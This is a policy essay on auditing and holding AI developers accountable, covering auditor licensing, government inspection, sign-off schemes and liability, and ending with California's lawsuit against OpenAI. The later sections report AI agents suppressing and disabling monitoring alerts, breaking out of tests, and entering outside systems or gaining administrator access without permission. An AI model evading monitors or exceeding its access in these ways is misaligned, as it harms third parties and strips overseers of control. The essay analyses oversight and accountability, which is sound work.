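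Companies that choose their own auditors may pick lenient ones, as many plants in Gujarat appear to have done. Illinois' ban on financial interests and its requirement to share the findings with the state offer some protection, but a developer could still replace a strict firm every year until it finds a lenient one. A simple addition would be to require the company to tell the attorney general whenever it changes auditors and why, and to include a copy of the departing auditor's reply.

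Cost is a weaker objection, at least for the largest companies. The smallest developer that would need a compliance audit under the FRONTIER Act would have earned just over $50 million and spent $1 billion on AI over three years. A $2 million audit would cost about 12 per cent of its average yearly revenue but only 0.6 per cent of its average yearly AI spending of $333 million, so it could probably afford one.

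### The case for licensing the auditors

Licensing is meant to remove the worst auditors while keeping the private market's skills. Fathom, the non-profit whose head described the shortage of evaluators, was the source of California's SB 813, according to the California Senate Rules Committee's *SB 813* (2026). State Senator Jerry McNerney, who wrote the law, argues that California had to take the lead on assessing AI risks because the federal government could not or would not. Virginia has ordered its officials to study a similar system.

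Companies can influence a licensing office as well as an auditor. SB 813 requires its working groups to include engineers from competing AI companies and safety experts. The engineers know which tests are practical, and rivals may be willing to expose one another's excuses. But all the companies benefit from criteria that are cheap to meet. Publishing the criteria, as the law requires, lets outsiders see the result. Publishing the first drafts too would show what the companies had persuaded the agency to change.

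A shortage of licensed assessors could also delay all developers. *National AI Rules Should Not Become a Privilege for Incumbents*, from the commentator's newsletter Amuse on X, compares the FRONTIER Act to a system of bridge inspections in which only three firms qualify and every appointment takes nine months. Such a delay would have the effect of a ban, and established companies could survive it more easily than new ones. The newsletter acknowledges that the bill limits this problem by requiring licensed assessors only for very large developers. The bill would also have the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, examine the market for assessors every year.

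That yearly study would detect a shortage but not fix it. Regulators could start with provisional licences for narrow jobs, such as checking a developer's security, and grant wider ones as firms gain experience. They would have to avoid licensing weak firms just to shorten the queue, since a poor audit by a federally licensed firm could mislead people more than no audit.

### The case for government inspectors

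According to the same newsletter, Representative Josh Gottheimer wants mandatory government review of the most advanced models and has said that third-party audits alone are not enough. Joseph Miller, the founder of PauseAI UK, a group that wants to slow AI development, told CBS News that companies probably won't take strong enough measures unless the government intervenes. Government inspectors don't risk losing a client, and they can use secret intelligence about hackers or weapons that a private auditor may not be allowed to see.

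In 2025, Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal proposed the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which would require developers of advanced AI systems to take part in a Department of Energy testing programme before releasing them. In September 2026, the senators were pressing congressional leaders for a vote on their AI bill, according to *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026).

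The UK's AI Security Institute has recruited enough skilled testers to find faults that developers then fixed, despite the common objection that governments can't pay enough to attract them. A government can also hire outside experts for a single job, as the EU's AI Office may do. But checking every major release from every large company would take many more people than testing a few models by agreement.

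Delay is a bigger problem if nobody may release a model until a government inspector approves it. An inspector who approves a dangerous model may be called before a congressional committee, while few people will notice if a useful model comes out three months late. The inspector has the same reasons to be too cautious as the reviewer in the earlier release example. Legislators could set a deadline, but they would have to decide, as companies do, whether a missed deadline counts as approval.

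Political control is harder to guard against. On his first day back in office in January 2025, Trump revoked Joe Biden's order placing requirements on AI developers. In June 2026 he signed a new order creating a voluntary government review of advanced models before release (PPC Land, *Trump signs AI order reviving the safety review he abolished*, 2026). Four months later, the law firm Crowell & Moring judged in *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) that the Accord's self-policing apparently went in the other direction. A president can end a review created by executive order by signing another order. Repealing a statute requires Congress, though a president can still appoint officials who won't enforce it.

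The three systems can be combined. The EU already lets companies choose their outside evaluators, while keeping its own power to test a model and remove it from the market. An American version could leave the yearly audits to licensed firms and have government inspectors repeat a random sample of their tests. This would work like the repeat measurements in Gujarat and need far fewer officials than inspecting every model. The inspectors would need the same records and model versions as the auditors, so the law would have to require developers to preserve them.

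## Who answers when a reviewed model does harm

An auditor can follow every rule in these laws and still pass a model that later helps someone commit a crime, or that breaks out of a test as OpenAI's agents did in July. Only the developer's managers can be to blame if it had no reviewers, but if reviewers took part, investigators also have to work out what each of them knew, what they vouched for and whether they could have stopped the release.

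### What accountability requires

In *Analysing and Assessing Accountability*, the public administration scholar Mark Bovens (2007) defines accountability as a relationship between an actor and a *forum*, a person or body such as a superior, a parliament or a court. The actor must explain and justify their conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. A chief executive who publishes a frank account of a failure is open, but is accountable in this sense only if somebody can question the account and act on the answers.

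| | Manager | Internal reviewer | Outside reviewer |
|---|---|---|---|
| What they must explain | Why they released the model on the evidence they had | What they checked and whom they told | What they could see, and why their conclusion follows from it |
| Who can question and judge them | The board, regulators and courts | The chief audit executive, the board and courts | The client's board, a licensing office if there is one, and courts |
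| What gets in the way | Directors rely on managers for information | Outsiders rarely see internal reports | Confidentiality terms and redactions |
| What they may face | Loss of pay or post, lawsuits | Dismissal, sometimes for being right | Loss of contracts or licence, lawsuits |

Managers can also be accountable to an outside reviewer, though usually only partly. METR can question Anthropic's staff and publish a judgement, but it can't fine the company or remove anyone. Managers face consequences for what METR finds only if directors, regulators or customers act on it.

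### Many hands

In *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials*, the political theorist Dennis Thompson (1980) described the *problem of many hands*. So many officials contribute to a government decision that it is hard, even in principle, to say who is morally responsible for the result. Blaming the most senior official ignores what that person could have known or prevented, and blaming the whole organisation blames people who objected as much as those who didn't. Thompson would hold officials responsible if their act or omission helped cause the outcome, unless they acted in ignorance or under compulsion. Ignorance does not excuse officials who should have known, and no official is excused because a colleague would have done the same.

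Suppose the developer that found a gap in its monitoring a week before release had launched anyway, and an incident had followed. Under Thompson's test, the product head who knew about the 200 missed actions and pressed for the launch would be responsible. Any staff who understood the finding but summarized it as a minor issue would be responsible too. The chief executive could plead ignorance only if he had no reason to ask for the full result.

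Thompson explains why blame is hard to assign, but his evidence is philosophical argument and examples from government, so it can't show how often people escape blame. A military accident shows how a second check can add to the difficulty. In April 1994, two American fighter pilots shot down two American helicopters over northern Iraq, killing 26 people. As Scott Snook recounts in *Friendly Fire* (2000), the lead pilot mistook the helicopters for Iraqi ones and asked his wingman to confirm. The wingman replied only that he saw two aircraft, and the lead pilot took this as agreement. Only one officer, a member of a radar plane's crew, was court-martialed, and he was acquitted.

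If the wingman had been required to say "I have identified these as Iraqi", he would probably have had to admit that he hadn't. Similarly, blame is clearer when a reviewer signs a claim that could prove false. "Reviewed by the safety team" contains no such claim, so managers and reviewers could still blame each other after an accident.

### When extra safeguards reduce care

In *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004), Scott Sagan, a political scientist who studies nuclear accidents, gives three reasons why adding guards might not make nuclear sites safer. First, a new guard might be a thief, or one fault might disable several protections at once. Second, each guard may take less care because others are watching. Third, managers who feel safer may take larger risks.

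OpenAI has already faced a version of the first danger. According to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026), California's complaint cites the company's October report that agents it used internally could suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring. If the safety team, internal audit and an embedded evaluator all depend on those alerts, one misbehaving agent could keep all three from detecting a problem.

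Sagan's evidence comes mainly from cases in which redundancy failed, so it can't show how often extra guards help. Experiments better support the idea that people do less when others are present. Darley and Latané (1968) had students talk over an intercom with someone who then appeared to have a seizure. Among students who thought nobody else could hear, 85 per cent went for help before the seizure ended. Among those who thought four others were listening, 31 per cent did. Later studies found a weaker effect in dangerous emergencies, and a reviewer with a named duty has less excuse for not acting than those students had.

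The evidence that protection makes people reckless is weaker. Cohen and Einav (2003) found that American seat belt laws saved lives, and found no significant evidence that belted drivers took less care. A developer should therefore not refuse a second reviewer only because it fears reviewers will become complacent, but it should tell each reviewer which checks nobody else will do.

### How American companies vouch for their accounts

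The Sarbanes-Oxley Act, the law that changed who hires a listed company's auditor, also gives managers and auditors separate claims to vouch for:

- *Executives certify.* Section 302 requires the chief executive and finance chief to sign every quarterly and annual report. They state that, to their knowledge, it contains no materially false statement and presents the company's finances fairly. They accept responsibility for its internal controls, and confirm that they have told the auditor and the board's audit committee about serious weaknesses and any fraud by managers.
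- *Managers assess.* Section 404(a) requires a yearly assessment by management of whether the controls over financial reporting work.
- *The auditor attests.* Section 404(b) requires the outside auditor to report on those controls too, though smaller companies are exempt.

The auditor's report does not replace the managers' own statements. An executive who wilfully certifies a false report can face a $5 million fine and 20 years in prison under another section of the Act.

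Even so, a signature doesn't prove what the signer knew. Richard Scrushy, who ran the hospital company HealthSouth, was the first chief executive to face charges of false certification under the Act. Five of his former finance chiefs pleaded guilty to taking part in the company's accounting fraud and testified against him, but a jury acquitted him in 2005. A certificate that covers only what the signer knows also gives executives some reason not to find out about problems. The Act counters this by making them responsible for controls that bring them important information.

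There is some evidence that the auditor's separate check pays for itself. *Benefits and Costs of Sarbanes-Oxley Section 404(b) Exemption* (Ge, Koester and McVay, 2017) estimates that small companies exempt from the check saved $388 million in audit fees between 2007 and 2014, but lost $719 million in earnings because they left weak controls unrepaired. The earnings figure depends on estimating which companies had weaknesses they did not disclose.

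### A sample sign-off for a release

An AI developer could divide the claims about a new model in the same way.

| Who signs | What they vouch for | What they do not vouch for |
|---|---|---|
| Research lead | Reviewers received every relevant test result, including failures, for the version going on sale | That the remaining risk is acceptable |
| Head of safety | The tests could detect the listed dangers, and the list of known gaps is complete to their knowledge | Dangers that nobody has thought to list |
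| Product head | The approved safeguards will be on for every customer | The quality of the safety tests |
| Chief executive | The release report is accurate to their knowledge, and they accept the remaining risk for the reasons given | Nothing they could have learned by asking |
| Outside evaluator | The tests they repeated gave the stated results, and the managers' assessment is fair on the evidence they saw | Records they could not see, which they list |
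| Board committee | They read the report and any objections, and allowed the release | The technical results |

Internal auditors could check a sample of past sign-offs against the evidence once a year and report to the board, but they would not sign off on each release.

In the monitoring example, the head of safety would list the gap in monitoring, and the chief executive would have to accept it in writing. If the product head had the gap removed from the report, investigators could discover this by comparing drafts. An outside evaluator who had tested the monitor only on undelegated work would have little to answer for if they had recorded that limit, but a great deal if they had written "the monitoring works".

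Lawyers will try to narrow each claim until it can hardly be false. A developer can limit this by settling the wording before a launch depends on it, and by publishing any line that a signatory changes or refuses to sign.

### Should passing an audit protect the developer?

An audit costs money, and victims' lawyers may later use its findings against the company. A developer that is free to refuse an audit may therefore prefer not to know what it would find. Dean Ball's *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) proposes rewarding developers that submit to a licensed private overseer with protection from lawsuits over other people's misuse of their models. An early draft of California's SB 813 similarly offered certified developers a defence against some injury claims. Since 2018, Ohio has offered companies that follow a recognised security standard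 a defence against certain lawsuits over data breaches.

Developers might pay for an audit to gain immunity and then stop making their models safer. Suppose a model has a 1 per cent chance of causing $500 million of harm, and an extra safeguard costing $2 million would cut the chance to 0.2 per cent. A developer that must pay for the harm expects to save $4 million in damages, so it buys the safeguard. If passing an audit removes all its liability and the auditor doesn't require this safeguard, the developer saves nothing by buying it.

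Connecticut chose a weaker reward in 2021. A company that follows a recognised security standard can avoid punitive damages after a data breach but must still compensate the victims. Under a similar rule, the developer in the example would still have a reason to buy the safeguard and would gain a reason to accept review. Any protection should also end if the company misled its reviewers. A 2002 federal law that protects sellers of approved anti-terrorism technology has a similar exception for sellers who commit fraud or wilful misconduct when they apply for approval.

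Gabriel Weil (2024) argues in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* that developers should pay for certain harms however careful they were, and that courts should use punitive damages in smaller cases to cover the risk of disasters too large for any company to pay for. Developers would then benefit from an audit only if it made harm less likely, so they would not be tempted to look for an auditor who certifies models easily. Careful and careless developers would pay the same for the same accident, though the careful ones should have fewer accidents.

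The argument for rewarding developers who undergo audits is weakest where audits are mandatory, as they will be for the largest developers in Illinois from 2028. Developers there need no incentive, and when a case depends on whether a company took reasonable care, the company can already offer a good audit as evidence.

### When victims can sue the auditor

In 1924 the accountants Touche, Niven certified the accounts of a New York rubber importer and supplied 32 copies, knowing that the company would show them to lenders. The importer was insolvent, and a lender that had relied on the certificate lost its money. In *Ultramares v. Touche* (1931), New York's highest court ruled that the lender could not sue for mere negligence because the accountants had not been working for it. Judge Benjamin Cardozo feared exposing accountants to "liability in an indeterminate amount for an indeterminate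 time to an indeterminate class". But the court allowed a claim for fraud, which could include certifying accounts without genuinely believing they were accurate.

California's Supreme Court also limited auditors' liability in *Bily v. Arthur Young* (1992), though it let people whom an auditor meant to influence sue over careless misstatements. These cases concerned lost money, and courts have been more willing to hold reviewers liable for physical injury. In 1969 a California appeals court let a woman who had slipped in new shoes sue the publisher of *Good Housekeeping* because she had relied on the magazine's seal of approval. An evaluator who tells the public that a model is safe may be more like the magazine than the auditors, but one who reports a few test results to a board has promised much less.

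Cardozo's worry about the scale of liability applies strongly to AI. A judgement for $500 million would be about seven times what METR raised in the six months to August 2026, and few non-profits would review models if one mistake could ruin them. As a compromise, Germany caps the liability of a listed company's financial auditor at €16 million for ordinary negligence, but sets no cap for gross negligence or deliberate wrongdoing.

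The FRONTIER Act relies on a different penalty: a reviewer loses its licence when a model it verified proves too dangerous. This would punish a bad reviewer without bankrupting an unlucky one, but it would not compensate victims. Legislators could also require reviewers to pay victims, up to a cap, when they ignored evidence in their own files. They could still protect evaluators from developers' lawsuits over unwelcome findings, as the AI Evaluator Forum asks in its letter, because those lawsuits are very different from claims by victims of a careless approval.

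### California's case against OpenAI

On 16 November 2026 California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI in San Francisco Superior Court over the Hugging Face break-in and other incidents. No court has ruled on the case. International Business Times UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026) describes two claims. Under the state's Unfair Competition Law, Bonta alleges that OpenAI made misleading statements about the safety of its testing and let agents enter other organisations' systems without permission. He also calls its conduct a public nuisance, a wrong that affects a community or a considerable number of people.

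The state attributes the break-in to choices inside the company. Bonta's office calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI tested models it knew to be dangerous, in a flawed environment and without proper oversight, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* adds that OpenAI allegedly "ignored or missed" signs that its agents had escaped, while assuring the public of strict controls and constant oversight. Which of the two it did matters for blame, because OpenAI would have known about signs it ignored, but would be at fault for missing them only if it should have been looking.

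According to the complaint, OpenAI told the attorney general that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. Not all of these incidents were cyberattacks. In one of them, an agent allegedly got into an Australian government portal for health statistics in June. In others, agents allegedly gained administrator-level access to critical systems inside OpenAI.

Bonta is suing the OpenAI Foundation, OpenAI Group and 100 unnamed defendants whom the state may identify later. PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* (2026) reports that Florida's June lawsuit over ChatGPT named Altman as well as five OpenAI companies. The Florida Attorney General's Office accuses him of ignoring internal and external safety warnings, a claim that is also unproven. A case against companies alone can change their procedures and recover money without establishing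 which manager made a bad decision or which reviewer objected.

Engadget's *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident* (2026) reports that California wants the court to order better monitoring and secure test environments. The state also wants OpenAI to return money gained through unfair competition, give up any profits from the alleged misconduct, and pay penalties of $2,500 per violation for each defendant. If a court counted each of 80 incidents as one violation, each defendant would owe $200,000. The court could count violations differently, but the orders and the loss of profits would probably matter more than the penalties to a company of OpenAI's size.

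OpenAI replies that the suit "appears to single out" one company over a problem that every major AI laboratory has identified. Its spokesman, Drew Pusateri, told the Associated Press that the company had strengthened its safeguards since the break-in and published detailed technical and independent reports. The point about other laboratories may affect how harshly people judge OpenAI, but common practice is not always a defence. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), an American appeals court held tugboat owners liable for failing to carry working radios, though few tugs had them. That was a negligence case, so it is only a rough guide to California's claims.

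The two sides also disagree about whether OpenAI has explained itself. The complaint says OpenAI answered the attorney general's subpoenas with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages, according to The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks* (2026), which cites the news site CyberScoop. OpenAI says it has briefed the attorney general's office several times and found no other incident as severe, as Myrow (2026) reports in *California sues OpenAI over AI agents hacking a software platform*. Daniel Ho, a law professor at Stanford, told Myrow that discovery, when each side must hand over evidence, could produce a fuller account of what happened. When METR and Redwood found gaps in OpenAI's logs, they could not compel the company to hand over evidence. A settlement before trial could keep much of the evidence from discovery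 out of public view.

Autonomous agents add another possible target for blame. *California AG Accuses OpenAI of Misleading and Endangering the Public* (Wells, 2026) quotes Bonta at a press conference: "I reject the notion that we can pass off the blame to machines." An agent can't give up profits or lose a job, so in Bovens's terms only the people and companies that built, tested and ran it can be accountable for what it did. They may include contractors. ITPro has linked incidents at OpenAI, Meta and Anthropic to misconfigurations by Irregular, an outside testing firm. A firm that sets up a test needs to answer for its own work, but the developer still decides whether to run a dangerous model in that test.

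### Testing Anthropic's promise

When Anthropic announced its partnership with Accenture, it said that embedded evaluators "do not reduce our accountability" but make it easier to verify, and that it remains responsible for the safety of its models. This is largely right about legal duties to the public, because Anthropic can't cancel a victim's claim by signing a contract with an evaluator. METR's access and right to publish should also force managers to explain more than they did before.

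The promise is less secure about consequences. Neither METR nor Accenture can impose any, and a favourable report could help Anthropic persuade a court or legislature that it had been careful. Anthropic could strengthen its promise by agreeing not to cite an evaluator's approval as a defence unless it also releases the evidence the evaluator relied on, at least to the court. It could also publish its response to each serious finding and name the executive responsible.

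Anthropic's staff might still check less carefully once they know that METR will look too. The company could test for this by planting faults in its monitoring and records, and comparing how many its employees catch with and without expecting an outside review.
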